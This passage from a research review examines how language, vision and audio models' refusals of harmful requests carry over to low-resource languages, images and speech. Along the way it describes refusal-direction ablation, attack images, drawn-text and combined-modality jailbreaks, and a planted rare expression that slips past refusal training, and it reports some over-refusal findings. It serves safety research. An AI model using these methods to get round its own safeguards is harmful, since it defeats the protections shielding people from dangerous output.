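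Yoruba was also their only clearly low-resource language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts.

| Compliance | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
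| English direction removed | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian direction removed | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir direction removed | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik direction removed | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English direction reduced refusals in every language. It even cut the already low refusal rates in Bashkir, from 12.1% to 2.3%, and in Tajik, from 8.0% to 0.9%. The Belarusian direction worked nearly as well, except in Bashkir.

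The Bashkir and Tajik directions were much less effective. Ivanova concludes that they don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That is a little too strong for Tajik, since removing the Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model comply less in Bashkir.

Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So the mechanism for refusing was available in all three languages, but strengthening its signal was not enough to make the model refuse reliably in Bashkir or Tajik. The study covers only one model, and its author, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations.

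### Evidence that models recognise harm they don't refuse

Aziz and colleagues tested the two explanations directly. They gave 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in each of ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, they refused only about 10% of harmless prompts.

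The researchers computed one direction from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it at the right layer cut refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. They then used the same direction to score prompts in the other languages.

The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a better than 85% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one, and even the weakest results were far above the 50% that random scores would give. This was often true in languages where the model rarely refused.

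But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tends to refuse when the score is above 6, and harmful prompts average 9 in English and 5 in Khmer, while harmless ones average 1 and −1. A threshold of 2 would separate harmful from harmless Khmer prompts well, but most of the harmful ones would still score below 6.

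Raising the low scores often restored refusals, as expected if low scores cause the failures. Low-resource languages needed a larger boost than high-resource ones. These results are the best evidence that in many of these failures the model recognises the harm but does not act on it. Studies of spoken requests and tool calls have reported a similar pattern.

Both the prompts and the judge give reason for caution. The harmful prompts came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions, so they differ in topic as well as harm. A model might separate them by words about weapons or hacking. The judge also counted garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so some of those non-refusals may resemble the unclear Somali answers in Dahir's test, which gave users nothing harmful.

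### A repair with 32 examples per class

Aziz and colleagues used this finding to develop a fix that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds a small classifier that uses the model's activations to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. They trained the classifier on prompts in the ten high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and set its threshold on the same data. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the fix adds the high-resource direction. Otherwise, it removes that direction.

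Across the three models and six low-resource languages, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on harmful prompts and from 9.9% to 12.7% on harmless ones. The table also shows selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points.

| | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Selectivity, unmodified | Selectivity, high-resource data only | Selectivity, with 32 + 32 examples |
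|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma got most of the repair's benefit without any examples in the target language. The repair made Llama worse when it didn't include such examples. Adding them made the repair help in all six languages, but Llama still failed to refuse more than half of the harmful prompts.

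The remaining failures had different causes in Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% of these prompts as harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of them correctly, but the model did not refuse them even after the boost. Qwen's worst language was Amharic, where the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful prompts but the model refused only 32%, so a low score can't be the only problem there.

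The researchers also tested the repair on IndoSafety, a collection of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. For prompts about local religious, ethnic and political sensitivities, detecting harm was apparently easier than getting Qwen and Llama to refuse. The classifier missed only about 3% of these prompts, but even after the boost, Qwen failed to refuse 39% of them and Llama 50%, compared with 8% for Gemma.

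### Languages where the signal may be missing

Ifebi and colleagues paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar structure and length, replacing only the harmful phrases. This makes the two groups harder to separate by general topic or style. They trained classifiers on the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, even where the models often complied with the harmful ones. This supports the idea that a model can recognise harm without refusing. But in Yoruba and Zulu the classifiers were close to chance in the models' late layers, and in Guarani the two kinds of prompt hardly separated at any layer. In these three languages, the models may not recognise the harm at all.

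The Yoruba result seems to conflict with that of Aziz and colleagues, who could separate harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts. The closer match between prompts could explain the difference. So could the choice of layer, since Aziz and colleagues scored prompts in the middle of the network.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much weaker signals in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts survives in another language, L:

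retained share = (d_L · d_English) ÷ (d_English · d_English)

The share would be 100% if the two differences were identical. It was below 10% in 11 of the 12 pairs of language and model in the main results, and 27% in the other, Swahili in Llama.

Half of the 12 shares were negative, so harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction in those cases. That contradicts Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Amharic and Swahili on Qwen2.5 and Llama. A small positive share would have fit the finding that harmful prompts score lower in low-resource languages.

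The methods differ enough to make the conflict hard to resolve. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose a separate layer for each model, while Oppong and colleagues used only English and reported their main results at layer 16. The choice of layer matters because *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that signals of harm peaked at different depths in different models. Aziz and colleagues also changed the activations and saw refusals return, whereas Oppong and colleagues only measured correlations. But Oppong and colleagues had native speakers correct their translations, while Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate with only automatic quality checks for their main test.

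Oppong and colleagues argue that models encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. They base this partly on the finding that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the same prompts produced very similar activations. But we would expect that similarity whether or not the model recognised the harm. Better evidence is a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request, since the model must have understood the request to write it.

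The evidence suggests that when a model complies with a harmful request in a language it reads moderately well, it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. In at least some languages that it reads very badly, it seems not to recognise the harm. A language's resource level doesn't show exactly where the first failure gives way to the second.

### How Sarvam-30B turns recognition into refusal

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked more closely at what happens between a model recognising harm and refusing. They compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages that reasons before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to only a few of its many specialised parts, called experts.

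In the middle of the network, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts was almost the same in every language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. But the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was much larger in English (37.4) than in the Indian languages (22 to 25). These results match Aziz and colleagues' finding that the harm signal is present but weaker outside English.

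When Sarvam-30B refused, most of the change in its activations came in the late layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm direction. This complicates the idea that a single direction both represents harm and produces the refusal. The harm signal can still cause refusals, because later layers can produce a different signal in response to it.

Adding the harm direction in a single pass through the network had almost no effect on the output, because the boost faded within about two layers. When the researchers added it again for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless prompts. Adding a random direction of the same size made the model refuse only about 13% of the harmful prompts. The 65% is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval from 50% to 78%.

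The languages also diverged in the late layers. In the middle of the network, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. By the last layer, the overlap was two at most. This could explain how a model can recognise harm the same way in several languages but refuse unevenly, although the study didn't test whether the divergence causes the failures.

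Kompella and Mahajan also found that part of the last layer suppressed refusal. Halving its strength made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had answered, while barely affecting its fluency or its answers to harmless prompts. Strengthening the parts that produce refusals garbled the text. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar arrangement of parts that produce and suppress refusal, but adjusting them was less effective.

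### Whether safety training reaches untrained languages

If a model refuses through a mechanism shared across languages, safety training in a few languages should help in others. An early study, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), found that training against toxic output in English also reduced it in other languages. How well the model matched sentences with their translations predicted this effect, which suggests that the effect depends on shared representations of meaning. The study covered only high- and medium-resource languages.

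Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested low-resource languages in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. Their method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a harmful request in both English and another language, with instructions to reason in English and answer in the other language. The student receives only the version in the other language. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Nobody has to write example answers, because the student learns from the model's own behaviour in English.

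The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested ten languages. The table shows failure rates on MultiJail before and after training, in the six languages without training data. A failure is an unsafe or invalid answer. The researchers tried two versions of the method, one that trains on text written by the student and one that uses the teacher's text. For each model, the table shows the version with the lower average failure rate, which was the student's text for Llama and the teacher's for Qwen.

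| Untrained language | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5% → 1.3% | 14.0% → 1.6% |
| Vietnamese | 13.7% → 1.6% | 10.5% → 2.2% |
| Korean | 17.5% → 1.3% | 13.3% → 2.9% |
| Thai | 10.8% → 1.9% | 9.5% → 2.9% |
| Javanese | 39.4% → 5.1% | 19.7% → 17.5% |
| Swahili | 69.5% → 4.1% | 94.9% → 63.8% |

Llama's improvement carried over to all six languages, including the two low-resource ones. Qwen improved greatly in the better-resourced languages but hardly at all in Javanese. Of Qwen's remaining 63.8 points in Swahili, 57.1 were invalid answers and only 6.7 were unsafe ones. Qin and colleagues found that Qwen reasoned safely in English but couldn't write a valid answer in Swahili. So the training carried over to Swahili, but Qwen's weak Swahili hid most of the improvement.

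How well training carries over also depends on the method. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers cut Llama's failures to 1.6% in Bengali, one of the training languages, but left them at 50.8% in Swahili. A developer who tested only the training languages would have thought the fine-tuned model far safer than it was. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48 to 18, while self-distillation left it unchanged.

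*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identified a small set of connections within models that carry safety behaviour from high-resource languages to others. Updating only those connections made models safer in the other languages while largely preserving their general abilities.

A model's failure rate can also fall because it refuses too much, which knowledge and maths tests would not reveal. Neuwinger and colleagues trained open models on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers in many languages. Safety improved nearly as much in untrained languages as in trained ones, but the models often became more likely to refuse harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. The increase was small for the Apertus models and substantial for Olmo, which had rarely refused such requests before. Developers therefore need to test models on harmless requests in the untrained languages too.

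### From small open models to frontier models

Outsiders can run these experiments only on open models, because the experiments require access to the activations. Most of the models studied are small (7 to 30 billion parameters) and date from 2024 or 2025. The experiments do show that a harmful answer in a low-resource language does not prove the model failed to recognise the harm. They also show that training in a few languages can make a model safer in others.

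They can't show how often either happens in a frontier model. Even among three models of similar size, Aziz and colleagues found different causes for the failures that remained, and their repair, which used no target-language examples, helped two models and harmed the third. Extrapolating to a much larger model with different safety training is far riskier.

The behaviour to be explained may also differ between models. Grok was less safe in English than in Bengali, the opposite of what we would expect if the harm signal were weaker in low-resource languages. Marx and Dunaiski found that plain translation rarely got commercial models to comply with harmful requests, so some of these models may have no large gap between languages to explain.

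Frontier models also usually reason before they answer, often at length. Reasoning might let a model work out in English what a Swahili request means and then refuse it, though Sarvam-30B reasoned mostly in English and still complied with harmful requests in Indian languages. A score taken at the end of the prompt may also miss decisions the model makes while reasoning. Frontier developers have the access needed to check this by scoring the reasoning as well as the prompt in each language they support.

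## Harmful requests and content in images

A vision-language model is a chat model that also accepts images. Developers usually build one from a language model already trained to refuse harmful written requests. Refusals learned in English often fail in Swahili, and refusals learned from text can fail similarly when the harmful part of a request is in an image.

### How a language model reads a picture

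Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, describe the usual design, in which an image passes through three components:

1. A **vision encoder** divides the image into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch shows.
2. A **projector**, which is a small network, converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for pieces of words.
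3. The **language model** reads the converted vectors together with those of the written request, as if the image were extra text.

Developers first train only the projector, on images with captions, until the language model can predict the captions from the converted vectors. Then they train the whole model to answer questions about images. Neither stage has to include harmful requests. The projector learns to produce vectors that the language model can describe, but a picture of a bomb may put the model in a different internal state from the word "bomb". If the state is different enough, the model may describe the picture accurately but fail to refuse a harmful request about it.

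In one version of LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model from 2023, the distance between image and text vectors was more than 30 times the distance between text vectors. Yang and colleagues tested about five open models of that generation on 750 harmful prompts with matching images. Models with a larger gap between image and text gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71, but with so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

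Their next experiment is better evidence, because they changed the gap and measured safety again. While training the projector, they penalised the average squared distance between the m image vectors v and the n text vectors t of each example:

penalty = (1/mn) Σ Σ ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

In a made-up example, an image has one vector, (4, 3), and its caption has two, (0, 0) and (1, −1). Both squared distances are 25, so the penalty is 25. If training moves the image vector to (1, 0), both squared distances fall to 1, and so does the penalty.

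The penalty reduced LLaVA-1.5's unsafe-response rate by up to 16.3%, depending on the test, without using any safety examples or making the model worse at ordinary tasks. So the gap seems to have caused part of the problem in these older models.

### Four ways to combine a request and an image

An image can play quite different roles in a harmful request:

- **Irrelevant image:** the written request is harmful and the image adds nothing.
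- **Drawn text:** the harmful words appear inside the image, as on a photographed sign or a screenshot.
- **Harmful picture, innocent question:** the picture shows something harmful, but the question has nothing to do with it.
- **Harm in combination:** the text and the image are each fairly harmless or incomplete, but together they ask for something harmful.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four on ten open vision-language models (VLMs) with 2 to 32 billion parameters. It paired each of 472 harmful aims with several images and three kinds of text: a direct harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. GPT-4o labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The table shows refusal rates averaged across the ten models.

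| Text | Image | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | None | 92.6% | 79–100% |
| Harmful request | Blank | 92.5% | 72–99% |
| Harmful request | Harmless photo | 95.0% | 77–100% |
| Harmful request | Harmful picture | 90.9% | 68–100% |
| Unrelated harmless question | None | 2.6% | 1–6% |
| Unrelated harmless question | Harmful picture | 18.0% | 4–42% |
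| Unrelated harmless question | Harmful drawn text | 29.2% | 11–60% |
| "List the steps" | Harmful picture | 65.3% | 10–93% |
| "List the steps" | Harmful drawn text | 87.5% | 62–100% |

When the written request was harmful, adding an image made little difference to refusal rates on average, but two models were exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused less often, with its refusal rate falling from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful picture. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the picture before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often, at 85.6% without an image and between 88% and 99% with one, including a blank one. A tester could not have predicted either change from the text-only results.

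When a harmful picture accompanied a harmless, unrelated question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Answering was usually right, since a helpful answer to an unrelated history question does no harm even if a violent picture is attached. The average refusal rate of 18% is therefore better understood as over-refusal. Li and colleagues take the low rates as a sign that refusals depend on the text, but the average was only 2.6% without an image, so the models were clearly not ignoring the pictures.

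The instruction to list the steps is a much better test, because all the harm comes from the image. With this instruction, the models refused 87.5% of the time when the harmful content was text drawn in the image, almost as often as when it was an ordinary written request, but only 65.3% of the time when it was a picture. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 62% of the drawn text and 10% of the pictures. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. The standard version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 93% of the pictures, while the version that reasons first refused 51%.

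Li and colleagues conclude that the models read the drawn words, which triggered the refusals they had learned for text. The result fits that explanation, but a picture is also more ambiguous than a sentence. A photo of someone in a laboratory could show drug production or a chemistry lesson, so a model might list the steps of a chemistry lesson, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

Li and colleagues chose aims that models generally refused in text, so the high refusal rates for written requests can't show how often models refuse less obvious harmful requests.

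### Fewer refusals but also fewer harmful answers

Another benchmark, *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this ambiguity matters a great deal. It measured unsafe answers instead of refusals. In about half of its test items, the harm is mainly in the image and the question sounds innocent. On these items, 11 open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters gave unsafe answers an average of 21.2% of the time when the image was a picture, 35.5% when it was drawn text and 40.1% when it combined both.

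So drawn text got more refusals than pictures in one study and more harmful answers than pictures in the other. InternVL3.5-8B, which both groups tested, shows the same pattern:

| InternVL3.5-8B | Harmful picture | Harmful drawn text |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, Li and colleagues | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Unsafe-response rate, Shi and colleagues | 17.0% | 35.4% |

The two test sets differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But both results make sense if drawn text conveys a harmful request more clearly than a picture does. A clearer request gives the model more reason to refuse, but also makes it easier to give a harmful answer if it doesn't. With a picture, the model may misunderstand the request and write something harmless. A low refusal rate on pictures is therefore weak evidence of danger, as it was for Somali.

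Models can also fail to understand requests whose harm depends on combining text and image. In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) moved the harmful words in written requests about cyberattacks, medical harm and hate speech into an image, leaving the rest as text. All four of the older open models they tested refused these versions less often. The drop was largest for medical requests, which the models had mostly refused when they were entirely text.

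But the models also had trouble with the format. They understood almost all of a set of harmless questions in plain text, but noticeably fewer when some of the words were in an image. Downer and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it was relevant to the harmful request, which keeps confused replies from inflating the unsafe-response rate. In a human check of 80 items, a quarter still had some harmful content in the text, which would have made them easier to refuse.

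### Where refusal happens inside the model

Li and colleagues also searched each model for individual neurons that cause refusals. Each neuron contributes one number to the model's internal state. To test a neuron, they replaced its value with its average on harmless requests and checked whether the model became less likely to begin its answer with a refusal.

They found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model for written requests, about 0.01% of the total. Replacing the values of all these neurons cut refusals of harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, though the drop ranged from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. In some models, the change mostly removed stock refusal phrases and had less effect on the decision to refuse.

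The same search with harmful pictures found between zero and nine neurons per model. Replacing their values had no consistent effect on new pictures, but replacing the values of the text neurons cut refusals of harmful pictures by 20 points on average. So when these models refuse a picture, they seem to rely partly on mechanisms they developed for text.

This was also true of three of the four models that their developers describe as natively multimodal, meaning they handle images by design instead of through an encoder added to a finished language model. The fourth, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, already refused so few of the pictures that there were few refusals to reduce. A more integrated design therefore doesn't guarantee that refusals will carry over from text to images.

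Li and colleagues also claim, less convincingly, that text safety in Qwen2.5-VL is concentrated in about five directions, while visual safety needs at least 50. They tested this by removing directions from the model's activations, much as researchers have removed refusal directions in text models. But removing the five text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, so most of the model's ability to refuse text requests must have survived. Removing 50 visual directions lowered refusals of pictures by 53 points, but removing random directions produced about half that drop.

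### Which property of an image matters

Attackers have designed images that make models answer requests they would refuse as plain text. These images differ from ordinary ones in many ways, so a high success rate doesn't show which difference matters. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), Chen, Dawoud and colleagues tried to separate the differences by changing the image while keeping the harmful instruction identical. They tested 313 harmful requests on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

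Most of the models rarely complied with a plain harmful request, with or without an unrelated harmless image. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that an irrelevant image makes little difference to newer models. Yang and colleagues had reported that even a blank image could make some older models comply. Published attack images raised the success rate substantially.

Chen and colleagues attributed an effect to a property only if no other measured property changed. Only one comparison met that standard. They took images that a generator had made to match each request and swapped them between requests, so the set of images stayed the same but each image no longer matched its request. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the swap lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points. On the other models, it had no detectable effect or the result was hard to interpret.

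A related image therefore seems to make an attack more effective, at least on one model. But the effect is only slightly larger than the disagreement between judge models, which was about 10 points.

Chen and colleagues also found that the number of smaller pictures in an attack image had no detectable effect when they kept the visibility of the harmful content constant. The number had seemed to matter in earlier experiments, but changing it had also changed how visible the harmful content was. They also compared two versions of an attack image that differed in padding and borders, and the success rates on Gemma-3-4B were 19 percentage points apart. That comparison used one answer per request, so some of the difference could be random. But if padding and borders can matter that much, a result from one image layout may not carry over even to another layout of the same content.

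Simple filters are unlikely to help. Measures of how much visual detail an image contains, such as its compressed file size, did not reliably distinguish pieces of attack images from ordinary photos.

### Whether weaknesses in language and images add up

Someone who writes in Finnish and attaches a screenshot departs from typed English in two ways. The combined increase in risk could be equal to, greater than, or less than the sum of the two separate increases. *Lingua-SafetyBench* allows researchers to check this with 100,440 pairs of harmful questions and images in ten languages. In about half of the pairs, the harm is mainly in the text, and the image is related but harmless. In the other half, the harm is mainly in the image, and Shi and colleagues redrew any text in the image in each language. At least two people reviewed every item.

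They compared English and Chinese, which are both very well-resourced, with Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. None of these eight is a low-resource language by the cutoffs introduced earlier, and several, including German, are high-resource.

| Unsafe-response rate | English and Chinese | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, harm mainly in text | 44.1% | 47.9% |
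| Open models, harm mainly in image | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3, harm mainly in text | 14.7% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3, harm mainly in image | 24.7% | 22.6% |

The overall averages for the open models are almost identical, at 39.3% in English and Chinese and 40.0% in the other eight languages, because two differences nearly cancel out. Models were less safe in the other eight languages when the harm was in the text, but slightly safer when it was in the image. The same reversal appeared with a second judge model.

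For three of the open models, Shi and colleagues also ran the text-dominant questions without an image and with an image of random noise. These results allow a direct test of whether the weaknesses add up.

| Unsafe-response rate | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 19.1% | 28.2% | 9.0 points |
| Noise image | 34.4% | 36.3% | 1.9 points |
| Related image | 43.8% | 47.9% | 4.1 points |

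In English and Chinese, adding a related image raised the rate by 24.6 points. Without an image, changing the language raised it by 9.0 points. If the two effects added up, the rate with both changes would be 19.1 + 24.6 + 9.0 = 52.8%, allowing for rounding. If they multiplied, it would be 64.5%. The actual rate was 47.9%, higher than with either change alone but lower than both of these figures.

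The gap between languages varied by model, though. For MiniCPM-V-4.5, it fell from 17 points without an image to 9 with one, and for Llama-3.2-V it fell from 9 to 2. InternVL3.5 had hardly any gap with or without an image.

The effect of the image is probably exaggerated too. Shi and colleagues wrote the questions to go with images, so some make little sense without one, and a reply that the model can't see an image counts as safe. This could explain why a meaningless noise image raised InternVL3.5's unsafe-response rate in English and Chinese from 24% to 51%, while a blank image barely changed how often it refused Li and colleagues' self-contained requests.

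Shi and colleagues suggest that when the harm is in the image, models are safer in the other eight languages because they interpret those images less well. In one example, a model gave a harmful answer to an English question about an image with drawn text, but misread the Arabic version and gave an irrelevant answer. If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear as models improve, as it did in the smaller Qwen models. With harm in the image, their unsafe-response rate in the other eight languages was 7.7 points lower than in English and Chinese for Qwen2-VL, 0.4 lower for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.5 higher for Qwen3-VL. The larger models fit the explanation less well, since Qwen3-VL-32B was still 2.5 points safer in the other languages.

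Shi and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens, which may also have affected the comparison. Al Sahili and colleagues had found that a cap three times as high cut off more answers in other languages than in English. A stricter cap could make the other languages look safer, but it can't explain the reversal by itself, because it applied to both halves of the benchmark.

When the harmful content is in the text, the gap between languages has widened as models have become safer. From Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL, the overall unsafe-response rate fell from 54% to 31%, but the gap grew from 2.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The newer models became safer in every language but improved most in English and Chinese.

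### Models that draw

Some chat models can also generate images, and a refusal that works for written answers may not work for pictures. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) use the term "modal aphasia" for a model's inability to describe in words what it can draw accurately.

Researchers asked ChatGPT with GPT-5 to reproduce nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The descriptions failed 45% of the accuracy checks, and the images failed about 6%. They then trained two open models to draw invented people from their names. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories, but when asked about these features in words, they did little better than guessing.

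To see whether this could undermine a safeguard, they chose feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They first taught Janus-Pro, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to draw feet in response to a very rare expression. They then trained it on text alone to refuse requests for pictures of feet, including deliberately misspelled requests. The model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24% of those that used the rare expression. It could still draw feet as well as before when the researchers made it start an image directly, which skips the point where it could refuse.

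Any refusal training can miss an unfamiliar synonym. In a written conversation, a model that doesn't know what an expression means probably can't give a harmful answer to it, but a model with modal aphasia can fail to recognise the expression in words and still draw what it refers to.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. The researchers planted the rare expression themselves, and refusal rates varied a lot across three training runs. Real training data could contain similar associations, such as code words that people use in forums to share illegal images. A developer who filters captions for known terms would miss them.

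Checking the finished picture is a natural remedy, since the check doesn't depend on how the user described the content. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI uses classifiers to screen each request before it reaches the image generator. A separate model that can read both text and images then checks the generator's inputs and the picture it produces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the developer's report on the model's safety, describes a newer version built on the same foundations. OpenAI tested that whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, so the results describe the generator and its filters together.

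### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI also tests how its chat models respond to harmful requests that combine text and images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models did about as well as their predecessors, with small declines that were not statistically significant. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

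These results are encouraging, but they don't show which of the open models' weaknesses the GPT models share. OpenAI describes the test as a set of forbidden requests that combine text and images, without separating harmful pictures from text drawn in an image or from harmful writing paired with an irrelevant image. A model could do well by refusing harmful writing and still miss a request whose harm is entirely in the picture.

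Outside tests show that commercial models can share at least some of these weaknesses. Gemini 3 gave unsafe answers to 24% of the *Lingua-SafetyBench* items that Shi and colleagues tried on it, close to the rates for two Qwen models much larger than those in the main test. Like the smaller open models, it gave unsafe answers most often when images combined a picture with drawn text (32%, compared with 16% for pictures alone). Its percentages are consistent with a sample of only 300 English and Chinese items for each source of harm. If the sample was that small, chance could easily explain the 2-point difference between languages on harmful images, but not the 13-point difference on harmful text.

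The findings about neurons and about the distance between image and text vectors are much harder to extend to commercial models, because outsiders can't examine those models' internals. The distance results also come from models that are now several generations old.

OpenAI also forecasts how often a new model will break its rules in ordinary use by having the model write replies to real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. But the estimate excludes conversations that included images or other media.

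## Speech and other audio

A spoken request can reach a language model in two ways. In a pipeline, speech-recognition software transcribes the recording and passes the transcript to the language model. In a direct audio model, an audio encoder and projector instead turn the sound into vectors that the language model processes alongside any text, much as a vision-language model processes an image.

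If a pipeline transcribes speech accurately before passing it to a language model, every text finding, good or bad, should still apply, because the model receives the same words that a tester would type. But the transcript loses the speaker's voice, so the pipeline can't respond differently to a child and an adult. A model that processes audio directly keeps the voice, and it contains a language model that has usually learned to refuse harmful typed requests. Testers have to measure whether speech triggers those refusals too.

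Some direct models behave almost like pipelines. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two direct models with pipelines built on the same language models. Ultravox was nearly indistinguishable from its pipeline, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. The pipelines did better in background noise.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested which part of a direct model its refusals depend on. At several points in five models, they removed the direction that separates harmful from harmless spoken requests and measured how strongly the model still favoured opening its answer with words like "I'm" (as in "I'm sorry") over words like "Sure". In Qwen2.5-Omni, this margin averaged 6.85. Removing the direction in the middle of the language model lowered it by 7.10, but removing the corresponding direction at the projector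 lowered it by only 0.01. A direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect of one computed from speech.

So Qwen2.5-Omni seems to refuse spoken requests largely through what its language model learned from text. The size of the effect is less certain, because only the harmless requests followed templates. With naturally worded harmless requests, the drop shrank to 1.79. A change in the first word also doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

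### A limit on the gap between text and speech

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, worked out how far apart the unsafe-response rates for spoken and typed versions of the same requests can be. The limit depends on how much the model's internal states differ between the two versions, measured by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same states:

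KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts more weight on states that are rare under Q. Here P describes the states that spoken requests produce and Q those that typed requests produce. If KL(P‖Q) is at most δ, then:

|unsafe rate in speech − unsafe rate in text| ≤ √(δ/2)

In the proof, each state has the same probability of leading to an unsafe answer whether speech or text produced it. The two unsafe rates therefore can't differ by more than the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of states. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to √(KL/2).

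As an invented example, suppose a model has only two internal states, and spoken requests produce the first one 50% of the time and typed requests 60% of the time. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. With δ = 0.02, the limit is √0.01 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The gap reaches this limit if the model always answers unsafely in the first state and never in the second, because its unsafe rates are then 50% for spoken requests and 60% for typed ones.

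The limit loosens quickly as δ grows, from 50 points at δ = 0.5 to 100 points at δ = 2. Two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points, so the result is useless once δ reaches 2.

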